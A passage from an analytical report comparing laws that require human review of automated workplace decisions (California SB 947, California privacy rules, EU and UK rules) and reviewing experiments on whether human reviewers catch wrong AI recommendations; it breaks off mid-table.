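California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 7, in 2025. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *CA Legislature OK’s McNerney’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’ to Ensure Human Oversight*, the bill would have barred employers from relying primarily on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers without human oversight. It would also have required employers to notify workers and job applicants about such systems, and stopped them from using customer ratings as a system's main input.

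Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he objected to notices for "even the most innocuous tools" and said that customer ratings can help employers reward good work. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto.

McNerney's second attempt, SB 947, left out the notices before use and the limit on customer ratings. Legislators then narrowed it further. The table compares the version that the Assembly committee considered in June 2026 with the signed law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026):

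| | June version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Reviewer's task | Conduct an "independent investigation" | Corroborate the decision |
| Data available on request | A copy of the last 12 months' data, with the system's output and the supporting evidence | A description of the data |
| Predicting behaviour | Banned as a basis for employment decisions | Banned as a way to punish workers for using their legal rights |

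The law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

### Two levels of reliance

SB 947 applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment, if the result materially affects people. It excludes databases and calculators. An employer might therefore argue that a program that adds up idle minutes, like Amazon's at Staten Island, is only a calculator. But according to an employer-side analysis in the National Law Review, attendance and productivity tools could be covered if their scores are used in personnel decisions.

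An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a human corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews.

If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer must not use it for the decision. The employer could still dismiss the same person for another reason, such as a supervisor's complaint. Most Californian employees work "at will", which means that an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason as long as the real reason is not illegal.

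An employer that relied primarily on the software must give the employee a separate written notice together with the decision. In the notice, the employer must state that the software was the main basis for the decision and that a human corroborated the output, name someone to contact, and explain that retaliation is illegal. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their data that the system used.

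### A dismissal at the call centre

Suppose the call centre from the earlier example is in San Diego and has 200 agents. In September 2027 its software flags ten of them. One agent's calls last 11 minutes on average, compared with 7 for the whole site, and the software drafts his letter of dismissal.

If the site manager signs the letter without looking at anything else, the employer has relied solely on the software and broken the law. So she asks a team leader to check the case. He opens the phone log, confirms the average of 11 minutes and reports that the score is correct. The manager signs the letter and attaches the notice.

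The team leader could have learned from the recordings that other agents transfer distressed callers to this man because he is good at calming them, and that those calls take longer. A team leader who knew this should have concluded that the score was misleading, and the employer would have had to discard it.

After his dismissal, the agent asks what data the system used, and the employer lists the length of his calls, the pauses between them and his customer ratings from March to August. This may be enough for him to guess what went wrong, but SB 947 does not expressly entitle him to his score, the weight of each measure or the cut-off. The contact person has no duty to reconsider the decision, and nobody had to hear his explanation before he was dismissed. Amazon's rules at Staten Island were stricter in this respect.

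### Whether checking the same data is enough

Read literally, the law lets the team leader corroborate the score with the log that produced it, because a reviewer may use the data behind the output "or" other information. The change from an "independent investigation" to corroboration supports this reading, since a court could infer that legislators considered a stricter duty and rejected it.

Rechecking the same data can catch some mistakes. If the software had confused two agents with similar names, or calculated an average of 11 minutes from calls that lasted 7, a reviewer could find the error in the log, but could not learn from it that long calls are a poor measure of this agent's work.

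The law can arguably be read more strictly. To corroborate something usually means to support it with further evidence, and the law forbids using output that the reviewer finds incomplete or misleading. A reviewer who looks only at the original data is unlikely to notice either problem. *California’s “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, takes the view that rubber-stamping will not satisfy the law, and advises employers to document the reviewer's analysis. That would rule out a signature without any check. It is less clear that it would rule out the team leader's check, because he opened the log and the figure was right.

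### What "primarily relies" decides

The law does not define primary reliance, and Crowell & Moring expect the meaning of the phrase to be the main dispute in early cases. The duty to corroborate, the notice and the employee's right to a description of the data all depend on whether there was primary reliance.

Suppose the San Diego manager reads the personnel files of all ten flagged agents, listens to some of their calls and dismisses four. The employer could argue that she relied mainly on the files and the calls. The dismissed agents could answer that she would never have opened their files without the software, and that agents with equally poor files kept their jobs because it had not flagged them. Both descriptions are accurate, so a court would have to decide whether reliance refers to the evidence that weighed most in her final decision or to her reason for reviewing those agents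 at all.

It could also ask how often managers depart from the software's recommendations, much as the German court in *SCHUFA* looked at how often banks refused loans to people with poor scores. The call centre manager kept six of the ten, which suggests the flag did not decide the outcome. If she had dismissed all ten, the employer would need to show the other evidence justified each dismissal.

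The first reading gives employers a good reason to investigate properly. But a manager who gathers more evidence relies less on the software, so the employee may lose the right to a notice and to a description of the data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's narrow reading of the GDPR has the same drawback for drivers.

The employer is also the first to judge how much it relied on the software. If it concludes that the software was only one factor, it sends no notice, and the employee may never find out that there was a score.

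### Who can enforce the law

SB 947 protects only employees, so independent contractors have no rights under it. The law contains no specific exception for gig workers, although a second article in the National Law Review, which criticises the law's weak enforcement, describes one. A contract driver like Stephen Normandin could argue that the company had wrongly classified him as a contractor, but without a ruling to that effect he would have no claim.

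Employees cannot sue for their own losses under the law either. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators deleted a provision from an earlier version that would have let them sue for damages. The Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's employment laws, can investigate and issue citations, and public prosecutors can go to court. Employees may also be able to use the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them sue for civil penalties on behalf of the state. The critical National Law Review article presents this route as available, while the employer-side analysis says only that employers may face attempts to use it.

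The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs an employer $100 in staff time, the penalty alone justifies the review only if the employer expects to be caught in at least one case in five. At Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, one violation for each of the roughly 300 productivity dismissals would have cost $150,000. A court can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which increases the employer's risk.

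The Californian law helps enforcers by shifting the burden of proof. Once they show that an employer used a system to make a decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Uber lost its appeal in Amsterdam largely because it could not produce evidence of this kind. However, the Californian clause first refers to using a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and only later mentions termination. "Deactivation" appears to be left over from the version that covered contractors. An employer could therefore argue that the burden does not shift in dismissal cases, although that reading would defeat much of the clause's purpose.

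Two groups of employers can partly avoid the law. A union contract can waive it if the waiver is explicit and the contract provides its own protection from algorithmic management. The law does not apply where a federal rule or contract for defence products or aircraft development makes the system reasonably necessary.

### California's privacy rules

A separate set of rules defines human involvement more precisely. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted them in July 2025, and businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027 (*California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). Significant decisions include those about employment and about work for independent contractors, so the rules may help some people whom SB 947 leaves out. The rules apply only to businesses large enough, or with enough personal data,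 to fall under the state's privacy act.

The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or comes so close that a business uses its output "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025) quotes the definition. For a decision to count as having human involvement, the reviewer must:

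- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

These requirements resemble the epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. The San Diego team leader would probably fail the second requirement because he ignored the recordings. He would fail the third if he could only report to the manager and she signed whatever he sent her.

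If a reviewer meets all three requirements, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. Otherwise, the business must give notice before using the technology, let people opt out (with some exceptions), and explain the technology's logic and the outcome on request. An employer can avoid these duties by giving a competent person real authority, which is probably good for employees as long as that person actually reviews the decisions.

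The California Privacy Protection Agency's first draft also covered technology that substantially "facilitates" a human decision. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed the definition to focus on riskier uses, simplify compliance and bring the rules closer to those of other jurisdictions. The agency left open the possibility of widening the definition later.

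California's two tests have different requirements, and Crowell & Moring warn that an employer that complies with SB 947 can still breach the privacy rules. SB 947 requires the reviewer to corroborate the decision but has no requirements for training or authority. The privacy rules require competence and authority, but do not require a business to discard an output that nobody can confirm.

### The Platform Work Directive

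The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who find work through an app or website, including the self-employed. It would protect an Uber driver in Lisbon but not an employee in an Amazon warehouse, which is roughly the reverse of SB 947. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If a state is late, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

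Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. This applies however much the platform relied on its software, so the dispute over "primarily relies" does not arise. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision. A platform may not dismiss or punish overseers for doing this job. SB 947 protects employees who complain, but it does not specifically protect a team leader who tells his manager that the score is wrong.

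Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. An evaluation could show that drivers in one district lose their accounts unusually often because of a closed road, a pattern that someone reviewing one case at a time might miss.

Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must therefore explain a decision even when a human took a real part in it. A worker who loses an account must receive written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the training and authority for the task. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a reasoned written reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible,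 pay compensation.

This would help the driver whose passenger asked to stop at a pharmacy. He would learn which detour Uber considered fraudulent and could explain it to someone able to restore his account. But he might be without income for two weeks, because the right to a review begins after the decision. Article 10 also does not specify what the human must examine before deciding. A reviewer who glanced at the map and agreed with the software could claim to have made the decision, and the driver would again depend on a court to rule on whether that was enough.

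### The AI Act and the Quality Jobs Act

The EU's AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it is intended for evaluating workers or for decisions on promotion or dismissal. The duties for such systems were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. The act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover software like Lavender or Maven.

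Article 14 applies mainly to the company that builds the system. The company must design the software so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The act does not require overseers to catch a set share of the system's mistakes, and only experiments can show whether awareness of automation bias helps them catch more.

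Article 26 sets duties for the organisation that uses the system. An employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months where it controls them, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant to the system's purpose. It must also inform workers and their representatives before using the system. Newsom objected to a similar notice requirement in SB 7, but the European duty applies to a narrower group of systems.

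If the call centre were in Lyon, its software vendor would have to show managers how to interpret the score, and the employer would have to train them. The requirement for relevant data might also lead someone to question whether call length measures good work. But neither article requires a manager to listen to the agent's calls before dismissing him. The act regulates the system and its oversight, and leaves the individual dismissal mostly to national employment law. Article 86 will let the agent ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

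The European Commission plans to propose a further law, the Quality Jobs Act, at the end of 2026. In December 2025 it began consulting unions and employers on subjects including algorithmic management. In the same month, the European Parliament called for rules under which a human would always decide on dismissals, disciplinary measures and changes in pay. The Parliament's request does not bind the Commission, and a proposal would need the approval of the Parliament and the member states before it could impose duties on employers.

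### The British test

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The act does not list what the reviewer must know or do, though the government can make regulations specifying when involvement is meaningful. If a significant decision is solely automated, the person affected can contest it before a human. The San Diego team leader's check would be a borderline case, since he took part in the decision but added nothing to the score.

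### How the laws compare

| | Trigger | Reviewer's duties | Worker's rights | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Primary reliance on software for discipline or dismissal; sole reliance is banned | Corroborate the decision; the employer must discard output that fails | Notice with the decision; description of own data | Labor Commissioner and prosecutors; $500 per violation, possible punitive damages |
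| California privacy rules | Significant decision without human involvement | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, have authority to change the decision | Notice before use, opt-out with exceptions, explanation | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| Platform Work Directive | Decision to restrict or end an account or contract | Take the decision; overseers need competence, training and authority | Written reasons, contact person, reply to a review request within two weeks | National authorities; fines up to the GDPR maximum |
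| AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk system used at work | Oversee the system with competence, training and authority | Notice, explanation of the system's role | National authorities; up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
| UK | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Not specified in detail | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention | Data protection regulator; up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of turnover |

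The Platform Work Directive is the strongest of these laws for a person who has lost work, because it gives them a right to a reasoned reply from someone who can reverse the decision. SB 947 has the clearest rule for outputs that nobody can confirm. A law that combined the two would cover more of the mistakes in the San Diego case, but only if it also required the reviewer to look beyond the original data.

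### Objections from employers and unions

Californian business groups told the Assembly committee that SB 947 would regulate even low-risk software, raise costs and expose small employers to expensive lawsuits over any mistake. They also feared that it would discourage the use of tools that can reduce bias. The signed law addresses part of this criticism, since its review and notice duties apply only to discipline and dismissal, and employees cannot sue for damages under it. But the groups are right that the undefined threshold creates uncertainty, and a cautious employer may send notices and keep records of reviews when the law requires neither.

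The unions behind the bill argued that employers already let software decide. They cited a 2025 survey by the website ResumeBuilder, in which 60 per cent of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those said they let it decide without human input. The survey is weak evidence of how many dismissals are automated, because it came from a commercial website and relied on managers' own descriptions. The unions had wanted more than they got, including protection for contractors. According to the critical article in the National Law Review, workers will remain vulnerable without a right to sue for lost wages.

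The disagreement in Europe is similar. The employers' federation BusinessEurope considers the existing laws sufficient and opposes another one, while the European Trade Union Confederation wants a directive on algorithmic management that covers every workplace, not only platforms. The employers have a point about overlap, since a platform may have to follow the GDPR, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive for the same decision. But when a person took a real part in the decision, neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gives a warehouse employee the right to a reasoned reply within two weeks.

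The time needed for review depends heavily on how often an employer disciplines people. If the San Diego call centre flags ten agents every three months and spends two hours on each, it needs 80 hours of review a year. Amazon's Staten Island warehouse issued 13,000 disciplinary notices in one year, and spending an hour on each would have required six or seven full-time reviewers.

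## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

The laws in California and Europe rely on reviewers to notice when a recommendation is wrong. Real cases seldom show how often reviewers do, because people may never learn which recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can give bad advice on purpose and count how many people reject it. They have done so with cadets identifying aircraft, students deciding on simulated drone strikes, people solving puzzles with a chatbot, and professionals choosing between applicants. How often participants followed bad advice varied widely, partly because only some of them could check it.

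### Aircraft identification at West Point

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to two groups. In May 2025, 236 cadets took it at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had taken it in 2022. The researchers picked them from a survey of 9,000 adults because, like the cadets, they had been to university and were in their late teens or early twenties.

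Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile by looking at the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave their own answer first. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

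The main results cover only the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer by comparing the picture with a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent.

These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that in the rounds with wrong advice, the cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The study had only 236 cadets, so their true rate could plausibly be between about 4 and 12 per cent.

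Even the adjusted figures include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not switch to it. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. If each group did as well in the easy rounds as in practice, wrong advice led the cadets to abandon about 11 per cent of their correct answers and the public about 35 per cent. The real shares may be higher, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

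The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the easy rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, which it interprets as algorithm aversion. But it counts people as following advice only if they change their answer, so a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept her answer when the AI agreed seems to count as having rejected correct advice. The totals support this reading. The cadets had about 516 easy rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been right in roughly 258 of them. The study lists 229 rejections, almost nine in ten of those 258, which is hard to believe because the cadets had probably reached the right answer themselves in most of those rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The measure is therefore poor evidence that people dismiss good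 advice nearly half the time.

The comparison of how the two groups responded to wrong advice is more informative, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were more familiar, and they were more often male and more likely to be studying science or engineering. They also knew more about AI, but neither this knowledge nor practice scores significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. West Point may teach a general habit of sticking to a judgment, or it may select people who already have it.

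The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they said testing was still under way. The description hardly affected the public's answers. Considering how well an adviser has been tested is sensible, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who relies on such a description needs to know whether the tests resembled the situation she faces. Patriot's tests, for example, did not resemble the conditions in Iraq.

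### Simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which participants had almost nothing to check the AI's advice against. In the first, 135 students worked with a humanlike robot that was either in the room or projected onto a screen. In the second, 423 American adults did the same task online.

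In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each. Each picture was marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol. The robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the identification before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed in half of the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. It had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

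The students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the rounds where the robot disagreed with them, and the online participants did so in 67.3 per cent. The students' initial answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but only 53.8 per cent of their final answers were right in the rounds where the robot disagreed. For the online group, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Some reversals corrected a mistake, and people who had started with the wrong answer were more likely to change it.

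The robot's humanlike appearance mattered little. People still changed their minds in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its assessments in a text box, so similar results could well occur with an ordinary screen.

It was reasonable for participants to defer to the robot when they were unsure. Those who reversed had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 50 out of 100, and the online group thought the robot was better at the task than they were. If it had been right 80 per cent of the time, replacing a hazy memory with its answer would usually have been an improvement. Their mistake was assuming it was competent. Its constant disagreement might have made them suspicious, but they never learned which answers were right, so they could not tell whether the robot or their own memory was at fault.

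Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may be more resistant to unreliable advice to kill than to unreliable advice to hold fire. This is encouraging, but participants in the simulation were not under pressure from a commander to find more targets.

Holbrook and colleagues state that their memory task does not resemble how armed forces identify threats. But it is like reviewing an opaque recommendation in one respect, because an officer who sees only a name and a score has no better evidence than a participant who half remembers a symbol. The West Point test is closer to the situation of an officer who can look at a recent photograph.

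People's own accounts of how they use AI advice may be more reassuring, but their stated reasons are weak evidence of how they would treat a wrong recommendation. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants with a robot adviser often questioned its moral authority, and none mentioned following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people may distrust a computer's ethics and still accept its claim that a building contains enemies.

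### Puzzles with a faulty chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, University of Pennsylvania researchers Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people wrong answers that they could have checked with a little arithmetic. In three experiments, 1,372 participants each solved seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost €11 together, and the notebook costs €10 more than the pen. Many people answer that the pen costs €1, but it costs 50 cents.

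Participants could ask a chatbot, GPT-4o, for help as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation each time.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time and its correct ones 92.7 per cent. People without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 per cent when it was set to answer wrongly. Having the chatbot raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong.

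The 80 per cent figure somewhat exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because most people without one also got the puzzles wrong, and many who accepted the false answer would have chosen it anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the damage, although it includes people who never asked the chatbot. The design still reveals a weakness in human review, which is that reviewers are unlikely to correct a model's mistake if they would have made it themselves.

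The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle and others unlimited time. Participants followed the chatbot's false answers about as often with the time limit (72.3 per cent) as without it (74.6 per cent). But the limit lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent on a puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot. Part of this drop may come from people who ran out of time, since Shaw and Nave counted a missing answer as wrong.

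In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's false answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without payment or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling the two apart rather than just more suspicious. The experiment cannot separate the effects of payment and feedback, because the same people received both. Even these participants solved fewer puzzles with a faulty chatbot (45.5 per cent) than with none (64.2 per cent).

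Another experiment, described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, used a model that was usually wrong. Paying participants raised their accuracy from 9 to 16 per cent, but people without AI reached 27 per cent.

The first Pennsylvania experiment shows how misleading an override rate can be. Suppose a manager reviews 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and overrides them at the same rates as the participants who consulted the chatbot. She rejects about 20 of the wrong recommendations and 66 of the correct ones. She accepts the other 80 wrong recommendations, and most of her overrides are mistakes, yet her employer could cite the 86 overrides as proof of an active review.

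Shaw and Nave call the behaviour they observed "cognitive surrender". Nave explains in an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026) that someone using a calculator delegates the arithmetic but stays in charge of the reasoning, while someone who surrenders adopts the AI's decision as her own without realising it. The experiments measured whether people followed false answers and how confident they were, which makes it harder to establish whether they realised they were adopting the AI's decision. Researchers on automation bias already call accepting a false answer an error of commission, so the new term mostly adds a theory about why it happens.

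Participants in Pennsylvania could choose whether to ask for advice. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw said that showing people an AI's answer differs from letting them choose whether, when and how to consult it. Someone who approves targets or dismissals usually receives the recommendation without asking. The participants who asked the chatbot may have been those who found a puzzle hardest, so the results could overstate how readily a confident expert would accept unrequested advice.

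### Professionals choosing applicants

Most of these participants had no experience of the task. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who did related work. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report on the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

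To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers had 528 members of the public add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The same people also played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models took account of gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used only age, education, income and an interview score.

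The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 successive pairs. A third decided alone, a third received recommendations from a fair model, and a third received them from a generic model. Professionals could earn more if the person they chose had done better in the task. The screen showed the model's grade for each characteristic, so anyone using the generic model could see that an applicant had gained points for being a man. The researchers had also warned them that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

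The warning and the visible grades did not stop the discrimination. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. The fair model reduced bias against women but not bias by nationality, because the professionals overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

The EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the European Commission, reports that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". Its later summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) emphasises that they followed discriminatory and fair models equally. Both descriptions can be true if the professionals followed each kind of model equally rarely. In that case, the main problem was that they treated discriminatory and fair recommendations alike, and excessive trust in software played a smaller part.

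The professionals also had a reason to follow the generic hiring model. It predicted applicants' performance correctly 91 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the fair model, although the researchers did not test either on a separate group of people. Because the professionals' pay depended on performance, those who followed the generic model may have been trying to do what the experiment rewarded. In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. These reviewers had the information and power to reject a recommendation, but many lacked what Sterz and colleagues call a fitting intention.

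Discrimination is also hard to recognise in a single decision. A man may deserve the job over a particular woman, so reviewers can see the bias only when the software prefers men across hundreds of pairs of candidates.

There is still little evidence on recruitment. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who studied gender bias in hiring, noted that few researchers had compared the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by people using AI.

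### Why the results differ

The best-known percentages from these studies should not be ranked against each other, because the researchers counted different things.

| | Could participants check the advice? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, from the picture they had just seen | Cadets followed about 8% of wrong advice, the public about 18% |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Hardly, they relied on memory | Participants reversed their answer in 58% and 67% of disagreements, whoever was right |
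| Shaw and Nave | Yes, with some arithmetic | Participants who consulted the chatbot accepted 80% of its false answers in the first experiment |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | They saw what the model favoured, but not how applicants had performed | Professionals followed discriminatory and fair models equally often |

A fairer comparison between the first two studies uses only people who had the right answer before the AI contradicted them, which gives rough estimates of 11 and 35 per cent for West Point. The comparison is still not exact, because Holbrook and colleagues' figures mix correct and incorrect first answers. But the cadets were clearly much harder to mislead than the people in the drone simulation.

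The chance to verify the advice probably explains much of this gap. In both experiments, participants committed to an answer before hearing the AI's, a remedy for automation bias that Sterz and colleagues mention. Committing first did not protect people whose answer was a vague memory. Writing down an opinion first will help a reviewer only if she has evidence for it.

The Pennsylvania puzzles show that giving reviewers evidence is not enough either. Participants could have found the mistake by adding the price of the pen to the price of the notebook, but most who received a false answer accepted it. They did not have to attempt the puzzle first, and the false answer looked right. Participants caught about twice as many errors when they had money at stake and learned their results. Similarly, a manager who receives the recordings behind a score also needs some reason to listen to them.

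Practice may have helped the cadets too, since they were good at the task before the AI gave any advice. General knowledge of AI is a less convincing explanation, because it did not predict who resisted wrong advice. If competence at the task matters more, a target analyst would benefit less from a course on how machine learning works than from practice at recognising a school in a satellite image. None of the experiments compared the two kinds of training directly.

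Time pressure affected trust less than one might expect. The 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles but no more likely to follow advice, and the cadets resisted most wrong advice even though they had only seconds to study each aircraft. A short review can work if a glance is enough to judge the recommendation. When a reviewer first has to find and read a file, the time limit may determine whether she can check anything at all. These experiments did not include such a search.

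The effect of high stakes is uncertain. Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of children and of the destruction caused by a drone strike, and participants reported taking the task seriously. They still deferred to random advice in most disagreements. Wanting to avoid a terrible mistake does not help people who cannot tell which choice is wrong. But decisions in the simulation could not kill anyone, and the payments in the other experiments were small. Real consequences might make people more careful, or more anxious to share the blame with a machine.

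### Commanders and managers at work

None of these studies observed a commander approving a strike or a manager dismissing an employee. The cadets will become officers, but they were about 22 years old and took a survey lasting around 12 minutes. The human resources professionals had relevant experience, but they were choosing strangers for a task that involved adding up numbers. A manager considering a dismissal may know the worker, so she may have more evidence but may also hold a grudge.

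The advice in the experiments was also wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate, about half the time at West Point and in Pennsylvania. Sterz and colleagues point out that people tend to pay less attention to a reliable system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Reviewers of a good system may therefore miss a larger share of its errors than the cadets did, even if there are fewer errors in total.

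Participants decided alone, and no superior told them how much to trust the AI. An army can order its officers to accept a model's output, as some Israeli officers say theirs did with Lavender. Kahn and colleagues point out that errors produced by such an order come from the organisation rather than from an individual's automation bias, and they suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Experiments with teams could also test whether a second reviewer catches errors that the first one missed or relies on the first reviewer's approval.

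All four studies also gave participants something to accept or reject, so they did not measure errors of omission. The West Point researchers acknowledge this gap in their design. It matters in cases like the Minab strike, where some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence and no flag appeared. A test for such errors would need to leave mistakes in the data, give the reviewer no alert, and record whether she looked for them.

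## What a substantive review would require

Software can explain its recommendations to help a reviewer judge them. A target's file could list the signals that raised its score, and a manager could read why the software ranked an employee near the bottom. In experiments, explanations have often made people more likely to accept an output whether or not it was right. They reduced mistakes mainly when they made the output easier to check.

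### When explanations help

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from an American law-school entrance test. Those who got advice from a model about as accurate as they were saw how confident it was, and some also saw the phrases or arguments supporting its answer. These explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy. For the beer reviews and the law-school questions, people who saw an argument for the model's answer did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the model's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

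In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found conditions in which explanations do help. Their 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, which ran through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The drawing made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest ones people accepted fewer wrong exits. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") did not help, because following them took about as much work as solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for a correct answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right.

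A proposed path through a maze is unusually easy to check because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A reviewer who confirms that a man shares a WhatsApp group with a militant still does not know whether the man is a militant himself.

Links to sources can make checking easier. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. An explanation raised agreement with its correct answers from 67 to 78 per cent, but also raised agreement with its wrong answers from 78 to 83 per cent. Links without an explanation raised agreement with correct answers to 73 per cent and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68 per cent. When participants saw both, they agreed with 77 per cent of the wrong answers, so adding the explanation removed most of that reduction. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed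 AI advisors* (2026) concludes from these results that cues which make an answer easier to check work differently from cues which make it look more authoritative.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of help. In the study, 162 people checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. The researchers had deliberately made 30 per cent of the details wrong. The table gives the average time for a correct judgment, and its other two columns are estimates calculated from the groups' average accuracy and acceptance rates.

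| What participants saw | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Time per answer |
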